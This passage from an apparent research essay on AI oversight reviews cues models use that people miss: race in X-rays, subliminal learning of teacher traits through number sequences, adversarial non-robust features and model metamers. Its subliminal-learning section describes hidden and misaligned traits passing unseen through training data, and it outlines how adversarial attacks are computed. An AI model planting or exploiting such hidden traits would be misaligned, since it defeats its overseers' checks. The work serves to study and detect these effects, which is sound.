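Gichoya and colleagues checked whether their networks relied on differences in how the images were taken. The networks did about as well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. But staff can use the same machine with different settings, or on patients in different positions, so the networks could still have relied on such differences. Nobody has yet shown how much of the signal would remain if every patient were X-rayed in exactly the same way.

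Radiologists can see that an image is underexposed but have no reason to connect that with race, so the part of the racial signal that comes from exposure goes unnoticed. That part may also be spread across several settings, each only slightly more common in one group. The rest of the signal is unexplained, and it is too early to say that people cannot detect it.

It may not matter much for oversight which of these is right. MIT News (2024) reports that the diagnostic models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest performance gaps between groups, which suggests that they may use demographic information as a shortcut. This correlation across models could have another cause. But an overseer listing the concepts that a chest X-ray model might use would probably have left out race before 2022, because the experts believed that the images did not contain it.

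### Traits that pass through number sequences

When people miss a cue in a photograph, they might have seen it if they had looked harder. There is less doubt with text, because a person can read every character the model receives. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

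In the usual experiment, the experimenters instruct a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, cats. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", normally a copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of these replies, without showing it the instructions about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. They train a control student in the same way on numbers from a model with no such instructions, so any difference between the two students' answers should come from the teacher's preference.

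Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and added actors and politicians. One of the largest effects came from the Qwen2.5-7B model with a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. The control student named Trump in about 0.06% of replies and the trained student in about 78%. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral, hardly changed. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues had transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences, which is why the effect worries people who train models on other models' output.

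### Looking for the trait in the data

Van der Weijden and colleagues searched the numbers for a sign of the preference. The panda-loving teacher favoured certain numbers, such as 123 and 678, but so did the control model. A simple classifier for telling the two models' sequences apart reached an AUC of 0.53, and they concluded that the sequences were "not meaningfully separable".

That is true of one sequence at a time, but the student trains on thousands. If the small advantage over 0.5 is real and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.53 means that the two groups' average scores differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Between two sets of 10,000 sequences, that difference would be about seven and a half standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. So, as with the sevens, the data may differ clearly as a whole even if the individual sequences look the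 same.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies could carry a preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number. Then they took sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number in its replies with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models they acquired only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. Frequencies are a large part of the cue in some models, while in others the teacher's choice of number in a particular context seems to matter more.

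A difference in frequencies would show an overseer that something had changed without showing what. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to recover the preference itself. They searched for the instructions that would make the original model most likely to write the teacher's numbers. For any instructions s, the average error in predicting the numbers is

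L(s) = H + D(s)

Here H is the unpredictability of the teacher's own output, which does not depend on s. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions under s are from the teacher's. D(s) is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's real instructions, so with enough unfiltered data no other instructions can do better than the real ones.

Such small differences add up over many digits. If 12% of a writer's digits are sevens and a model assigns sevens a probability of 10%, then D = 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90), which is about 0.0021 per digit. Over 10,000 digits this comes to about 21, so the whole set is about e^21 times, or more than a billion times, as likely under the correct probability as under the model's.

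Finding the best instructions is difficult because there are so many possible sentences. Hu and colleagues used an optimiser to adjust 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the words of the instructions, then asked the model to put them into English and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also asks the model to put the optimised numbers into words succeeded in 17 of 20. Seven other search methods never named the animal, and several returned gibberish.

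The successful methods describe the numbers' effect on the model but not the pattern in the numbers. An overseer could learn that a dataset encourages a love of cats without knowing which numbers have that effect or why. That might be enough to decide not to use the dataset. This approach would not work for everything. Hu and colleagues studied data that someone had deliberately given a hidden trait, mostly through written instructions, and the recovered text can include details the model made up.

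### The dispute over the cause

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under certain assumptions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student would acquire the teacher's preference too. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame a common shortcut in training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

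W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and r, the rank, sets how complicated the change can be. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 65,536.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 9% of replies before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% of replies at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A student trained with "You are ChatGPT" in its instructions mentioned wolves in 98% of replies when that line was present and 13% when there were no instructions. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student could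 learn the teacher's digit frequencies directly, but that a limited adapter sometimes reproduces them by learning the teacher's preference.

Calling the effect an "artifact" now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights with the simplest standard optimiser, so it does not require LoRA. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, so it does not require a common origin either, though a common origin helps a great deal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Longer training could strengthen the effect, but it also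 made the students worse at ordinary language.

Hu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these results. Their method recovered the teacher's preference even from data that hardly affected the student, which suggests that the data usually contains the information and that the training method determines whether the student picks it up. Two Llama models that barely changed under the standard method did acquire preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the models' instructions, or trained only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues hope that whatever protects Ministral could protect other models. It might, but the Llama results suggest trying other training methods on Ministral before relying on that protection.

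Of the three cases, subliminal learning best supports premise 2, provided that aggregate cues count. A person can read every number, but practice seems unlikely to help anyone detect a preference for pandas in them. It also supports premise 1, because the student acquires the preference just by getting better at predicting numbers. It gives much less support to premise 4, since "loves cats" is an ordinary human description and Hu and colleagues recovered it. However, they needed the model itself to do so, because the connection between the numbers and cats depends on the model's weights, whereas a biologist could measure ultraviolet light without a bee.

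## Non-robust features in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a well-known one, a photograph of a panda to which researchers added a faint pattern. A person still sees a panda, but an image classifier labeled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

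To find such a pattern, an attacker who has the network's weights calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeats the process many times, reducing the total change whenever it exceeds a set limit. The limit may apply to each brightness value, for example 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or to the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

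Many patterns that fooled one network also fooled others, often into giving the same wrong answer, although researchers had first expected each pattern to fool only one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that different networks learn the same faint regularities from ordinary photographs, and that the attacker's pattern alters those regularities. If so, these regularities could be the undetectable cues that premise 2 requires.

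### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats, with the label y = +1, from dogs, with the label y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For some ρ greater than 0, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

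E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second condition for every γ ≥ 0.

For example, a classifier might distinguish cats from dogs using two measurements from each photograph. Ear shape is +10 for most cats and −10 for most dogs, but has the wrong sign in 10% of photographs. A faint texture is +0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog. Dividing the first by 10 and the second by 0.1 gives two features, each with a value f of +1 or −1. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the average of y·f is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for ear shape and 1 for the texture, so the texture is the more useful feature.

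If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.5, the ear feature moves by at most 0.05. Its average stays at 0.75 or above, so ear shape is robust. The texture feature can move by 5, which lowers its average from 1 to −4, so texture is non-robust. A classifier that adds the two features gives a typical cat a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and labels it "cat". After the attack, the score is 0.95 − 4 = −3.05 and the label is "dog", although the ear measurement has fallen only from 10 to 9.5.

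A classifier's reliance on such a faint signal can be statistically justified. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred on +μ and −μ. If the measurements vary independently, the best classifier multiplies each one by μ/σ², where σ² is its variance within a class. An ear measurement with μ = 10 and σ = 10 gets a weight of 0.1. A texture measurement with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05 gets a weight of 40, because it hardly varies within a class.

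Training the classifier to withstand attacks is roughly like adding noise to every measurement. If the noise adds a variance of 1, both weights are about 0.1, and the faint texture loses its advantage. Noise in a bee's receptors limits the bee in much the same way.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and ships. They limited the overall size of most changes to 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in one photograph, shifts each value by about 2 steps out of 255.

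In their first experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They first used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to rely mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, they then took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They gave the adjusted photograph the original's label. Whatever remained of the unrelated photograph had no connection with that label, so only the features that the robust network used should have remained useful for predicting it. As a control, they made another set of images in the same way using a standard network.

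| Training images and method | Ordinary test images | Attacks of size 0.25 | Attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the standard network, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

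The network in the third row resisted many attacks although it had never trained on one, so the vulnerability must depend partly on which features the training images contain. In the first two rows, training a network not to use non-robust features lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by about four percentage points, which is a rough estimate of how much those features contribute to accuracy.

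The second experiment matters more for premise 2. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training photograph just enough for a standard network to put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a cat might now be labelled "deer" and contain a faint pattern that makes networks classify it as a deer. A person would see a mislabelled cat. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

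When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs of animals in nine groups, it got 87.9% right.

Gabriel Goh explored a weakness of using random labels in a published comment. The attacker's pattern can add a little ordinary, visible evidence for the new class, and the network might learn from that. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that a stricter version of the experiment rules this out. It gives every class the label of the next one, so cats become "deer" and deer become "dogs". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call an ordinary deer a dog. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, only 16.2% of its answers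 followed the shifted labels.

This supports premise 1 because the network could have fitted the training labels with a visible rule, such as calling every cat a "deer", but it more often followed the faint features. That preference depends on details of the set-up, however. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the experiment with a limit on the overall size of the change, and 33.2% of answers were correct while 27.3% followed the shifted labels. With a limit on the change to each brightness value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Networks clearly learn the faint features in both cases.

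The result supports premise 2 because the test photographs were unaltered. Features that help classify them must exist in ordinary photographs, not only in an attacker's patterns. These features also don't seem to be specific to one test set, since the network trained on shifted labels got 44% right on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set.

The argument still has a gap. People cannot see the attacker's change in these experiments, but in an ordinary photograph, the same feature might be part of something they see clearly.

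### Objections and replies

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Eric Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that nobody has altered, so the new network in the second experiment may just have been copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying works only if the old network's mistakes reflect useful features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on such mistakes would classify many real frogs correctly. This is a good defence of the claim that the features are useful. But people can see a green background, so learning from apparently mislabelled images does not by itself show that a feature is invisible. The only evidence of invisibility is the small size of the attacker's changes.

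Nakkiran's main objection is that some adversarial examples involve no shared feature. Nakkiran trained ten more networks and searched for image changes that fooled the original network but not the other ten. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on these examples with shifted labels learned to match the images' visible content to those labels, so it classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. The patterns were flaws in one network that other networks could learn nothing useful from.

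Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran also calls their definition vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that gives the same values on all ordinary images. For example, one could take ear shape and add a useless term that reacts only to an attacker's pattern. Replying to a similar point from Goh, Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such combinations, but argue that their experiment excludes them. If the features were such combinations, they argue, an attack would reverse only the useless term. The images would keep their original ear shape but carry the wrong label, so a new network trained on these images would fail on ordinary photographs.

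Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds of example are. They ran the original and altered images through four other networks of the same design and measured how far the networks' average output moved. An attack's score is this movement divided by the usual distance between outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. For example, if the average outputs for a typical cat and a typical deer are 0.8 apart, and an attack on a cat photograph moves the average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05, which suggests a flaw in the attacked network. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the cat had become a deer.

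For a standard network on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each brightness value by only 1 step out of 255. The share was 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. So flaws in single networks account for many of the smallest attacks, while shared features account for nearly all of the larger ones. The method may overcount flaws because it assumes that networks of the same design learn the same features, so it would count a real regularity that only one network had learned as a flaw.

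*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether the shared features are useful beyond learning from labels. The networks in the original experiments learned from labels, but Li and colleagues also tried three methods that learn from images without them: matching differently cropped or coloured versions of one photograph (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They applied each method to images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations. In the worst case for each kind of feature, robust features preserved 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, and non-robust features preserved 31%. On a collection with more classes, the figures were 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust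 features shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This sets a higher standard than premise 2 requires. A feature that helps to classify unaltered photographs is useful to the classifier, even if another training method would not pick it up. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning. Networks trained on those features reached 60% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 19% with supervised learning. Each training method may therefore have its own non-robust features, which would give an overseer more features to describe.

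Crawford and colleagues found that removing non-robust features from the training data, as overseers might hope to do, was a poor way to avoid the problem. When an attacker could change each brightness value by 8 steps, a network with adversarial training classified 61.6% of images correctly, while a network with standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network classified only 2.0% correctly. Most of the successful attacks on the second network appeared to use non-robust features, which suggests that it had learned them from images meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes images as well as on what the images contain.

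### Faint features as parts of visible things

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small details of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to statistical accidents of the dataset. If so, these features may not be so strange, because they respond to part of something that people can see.

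To test whether robust and non-robust features are separate, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images with shifted labels, as in the stricter experiment, so that only non-robust features could help them classify images correctly. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were separate, the networks should have done worse than guessing, because any robust features they had learned would have led them to the wrong class. Instead, they got 22% to 24% right on an animal dataset with nine classes, where guessing would get 11%, and 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum, since the robust features were pushing the networks towards wrong answers. The experiment shows that some non-robust features overlap with visible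 ones, but not that most do.

This matters for premise 4. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we can't expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on non-robust features. That seems too strong. If a feature responds to a certain arrangement of pixels at the edge of a dog's nose, "part of the nose" is a meaningful description, and it is correct but incomplete. An overseer could not use it to work out which tiny change to the nose would make the network label the image "cat". For that, the overseer would need to measure the feature's response, much as biologists had to measure a bee's response to each wavelength.

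### Signal, noise or artefact

A feature can predict a label without being a property of the animal in the photograph. Buckner argues that the debate has relied too much on sorting features into signal or noise, and adds a third category, the artefact, which comes partly from how a system processes its input. For instance, a lens flare gives reliable information about the position and brightness of a light source, but its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light.

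Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When engineers approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps suddenly. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but it would be wrong to read it as the signal's value.

Buckner connects non-robust features with a problem about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements imply different colours for emeralds after t, and Goodman asked what justifies preferring the first. W.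 V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that picks out properties worth generalising from.

Quine's answer gives people some reason to trust their own categories, but it doesn't show that other categories would fail. Non-robust features seem to be a case where other categories succeed, since they generalise to new photographs although people would not group photographs by them. Buckner speculates that networks that predict protein folding may succeed partly because they use similar patterns, spread across the whole molecule. If so, scientists could have good reason to use a feature they do not understand, provided they had some way to tell whether it was an artefact that would mislead them.

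Buckner suggests two tests of whether a feature is an artefact. The first is to train networks in many different ways. If the same feature keeps appearing, it is less likely to be an artefact of one method. The results of Li and colleagues count in favour of the artefact view by this test. The second is to change the feature and check the network's prediction. If changing a pattern in a protein produced the predicted fold, the pattern would be more than a by-product of the network's processing. The fact that people cannot see a feature is not evidence either way, because some birds see real colours in plumage that looks dull to people.

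An artefact still affects the model's answers, so it remains a problem for overseers, but recognising it as an artefact changes where to look for a description. Nobody could explain a lens flare by studying only the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can describe it accurately. Similarly, some features that seem impossible to describe as properties of animals might have a reasonably clear description as products of a network's design.

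### How far people share these features

People may be somewhat sensitive to adversarial changes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess which label a network had given to an image designed to fool it, even when the image looked like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the study controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

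*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a better test of the present question, because it used photographs with subtle changes. In one experiment, 389 people looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, the researchers had altered one version so that networks would classify it as a sheep and the other so that they would classify it as a chair, though the photograph showed neither. When asked which version looked more like a sheep, people favoured the one altered to be classified that way by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and larger changes had larger effects.

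In another experiment, people chose between the altered image and a version in which the same change was flipped from left to right. The flipped change was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture. People again favoured the version that the networks favoured, by a similar amount, so they were not reacting only to how much the image had changed.

These results make the mismatch look more like a difference of degree. At least some of what sways the networks also sways people, who may detect part of the cue without being able to name it. The difference is still very large. An attack can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero, whereas a 6-point bias in a person's choices would stand out clearly from chance only after about 400 choices.

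Another way to compare people with networks is to measure the fineness of the detail each relies on. Spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across an image, so broad shapes have low frequencies and fine texture has high ones. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to one narrow frequency band at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. A person or network depends on a band if a little noise in it greatly reduces accuracy.

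People depended on a band of frequencies one octave wide, so its highest frequency was about twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to four octaves wide, with the highest frequency about 4 to 16 times the lowest, and extended both above and below the human band. Noise in those outer regions would therefore impair a network but barely affect a person.

People may be able to see frequencies outside the band they use to recognise objects. Subramanian and colleagues cite evidence that people use higher frequencies to tell textures apart than to recognise objects. A person might therefore be able to see the detail that a network uses to recognise a dog but ignore it when deciding whether the animal is a dog, which would make the detail an unnoticed cue.

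In the same study, adversarial training made networks harder to fool but also widened their frequency bands, taking them further from the human band. An overseer who used such training to remove non-robust features could therefore end up with a more reliable classifier that still recognises objects by detail people do not use.

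## Inputs that a model treats as alike and people tell apart

A network that relies on non-robust features responds to differences that people overlook. Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people, just as the jumping spider pounces on a stick-figure mosquito whether the drawing is whole or in pieces. An overseer can easily miss this insensitivity because ordinary test photographs don't reveal it.

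Researchers can look for such cases by building inputs called model metamers. Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same to an observer. For a bee, pure blue-green light and the right mixture of orange and blue are metamers. A model metamer is an input built to produce nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural input, even if it looks or sounds very different to a person.

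### How people did with model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with a natural photograph, of a bear for example, and an image of random noise. They recorded the photograph's activations A at one stage of a network. Then they adjusted the noise in up to 24,000 small steps, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce

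‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A′ is the list of activations for the adjusted noise, and the bars denote a list's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They kept the result only if the network put it in the same class as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired training images matched each other. Nothing in the procedure pushed the image towards or away from looking like a bear.

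A match at one stage carries over to all later stages. If a stage adds two brightness values, for example, the pairs (2, 6) and (7, 1) both give 8. Later stages receive only the 8, so they cannot respond to the difference between the pairs. A metamer built at an early stage therefore has to preserve almost everything in the photograph, while one built at a late stage has to preserve only what the network has kept by then.

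People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6%. Under similar conditions, people had recognised about 89% of natural photographs. For most networks, people could recognise metamers from the early stages, but their scores fell at later stages and were close to guessing by the end. These networks included some of the best available predictors of activity in the visual brain. Many of the late metamers looked like coloured static, and people's answers had no reliable pattern, so the static didn't seem to suggest the original object even faintly.

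Feather and colleagues found the same mismatch in hearing. They took two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip and built metamers, sounds that matched real speech at a given stage of the network. Listeners, choosing from 793 words, recognised far fewer words in the metamers matched at late stages, which sounded like noise.

Networks trained without labels showed a similar problem. It also persisted in networks trained on images altered to make texture a poor guide to the category.

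Good scores at the early stages are weak evidence that people and networks perceive inputs alike. A network that only copied its input would score perfectly, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. The late stages are more informative, and are where one would expect to find something like the concept "bear".

### Showing one network another's metamers

Much of what a standard network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network, so overseers may not be able to study one network and apply the results to the rest. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from ResNet50, a standard network. Across all the stages tested, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly ones that people also recognised.

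Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found that networks with related designs are more likely to treat the same images as alike. They fitted 80 networks from 15 families to recordings of people's brain activity, and built images that preserved the activity predicted by every network in one family. They then measured how far these images changed the predictions of each family, where 0 means no change and 1 is the typical difference between unrelated photographs. The average change was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families. The within-family figure is low partly because the images were made to fit those networks. But 0.413 is well below 1, so other families ignore some of the same differences. These models predict activity in two visual areas, so the result may not carry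 over to a classifier's final stages.

Matching several networks at once should remove some of the peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). On average, other networks recognised about 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with under 20% in most of their earlier experiments. The gain depended on the design. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition only with networks, so their results don't show how well people would recognise the metamers.

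An overseer can use other networks as a quick first check for metamers that people would fail to recognise. But a list of the differences that one network ignores would be a poor guide to those that another ignores.

People may have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can build metamers for an individual person in this way, because that would require access to all the activity and connections in that person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, since some changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

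### How much a network counts as a cat

A metamer matches one photograph. One can also ask for everything that a network would call a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

Here x is an image made of D brightness values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c. The threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072.

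To sample this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of random noise. They change every pixel value slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of "cat", reset any value that has gone below 0 or above 1, and repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9. They repeat this process with new noise to produce up to a million samples.

They use two estimates of how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across different directions:

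d_PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. For three directions with variances of 2, 2 and 2, the ratio is 36/12 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variance is along one direction.

The participation ratio can overstate the dimension of a curved set. A long, tangled thread, for example, is one-dimensional but can spread through a whole room. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate deals with this by using only small neighbourhoods. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the probability that this ratio is below m is 1 − m^(−d), so half of the ratios should fall below 2^(1/d), which is about 1.41 in 2 dimensions and 1.035 in 20. A reliable estimate in hundreds of dimensions would need more samples than anyone could collect, and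 too few samples make the estimate too low, so the figures for networks are minimums.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate: network | Nearest-neighbour estimate: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,000 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
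| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly, but its samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension had only two possible values, 20 dimensions would give about a million images and 3,000 would give about 10^903.

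CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images that scored at least 0.6 as a match for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of random letters gave a set with about as many dimensions as the meaningful phrases did. But natural images typically score only about 0.3 for a simple phrase, and noise scores about 0.25. The set above 0.6 therefore leaves out most real photographs of the thing described, so it is a questionable substitute for the set of images CLIP treats as bedrooms.

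The comparison with people is also uneven because the human figure is based only on natural photographs. People recognise cats in drawings and badly damaged pictures too, so the figure is probably too low. They also recognise a cat after a faint change to any pixel, so in the strict mathematical sense their set probably has all 3,072 dimensions, as does any network's. But faint noise would not bring the participation ratio for people near 3,000. Adding 3,052 directions with a variance of 0.001 to 20 directions with a variance of 1 raises the ratio only from 20 to about 27.

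### Why a larger set would be closer to every image

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these enormous sets explain adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills most of the space of possible images, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

They work this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

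(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In every direction that the ellipsoid does not span, the point is off by that much on average. For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. For d = 3,000, it is 72/6 = 12.

The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions it spans. In simulations, the squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions, close to the average of 512 between two random points. It was about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072 dimensions. The first term is zero for these, so the 50 comes entirely from the ellipsoid's limited size.

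The ellipsoid predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts the size. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255 moves the input a squared distance of about 3, far short of 50. The evidence for the explanation therefore comes from measurements of real networks.

Salvatore and colleagues compared the sets of inputs that 18 CIFAR-10 networks treat as alike. The networks ranged from one that failed under every attack to some that withstood most of them. Networks that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions. Their sets were also further from random images, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with almost zero for the networks whose sets had the most dimensions. Distances from natural photographs were slightly shorter and ranked the networks in the same order. More robust ImageNet networks also had sets with fewer dimensions.

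This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. None of the networks had been trained to reduce that number, and adversarial training could cause both the reduction and the robustness. The distance and the participation ratio are also not independent measurements. Each sample starts as random noise, which spreads evenly in all directions. If the "cat" set is close to every starting point, the samples hardly move and keep nearly all of that spread, so a short distance tends to produce a high participation ratio.

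### Whether static matters to an overseer

One could reasonably argue that this mismatch doesn't matter, because a camera will almost never produce one of these images by chance. If a hospital's network reads real scans correctly, its response to static makes little difference to patients, and the hospital could reject anything that doesn't look like a scan. Feather and colleagues themselves find it unsurprising that systems that agree on natural images and sounds can differ on other inputs, because the training data doesn't specify how a network should respond to them.

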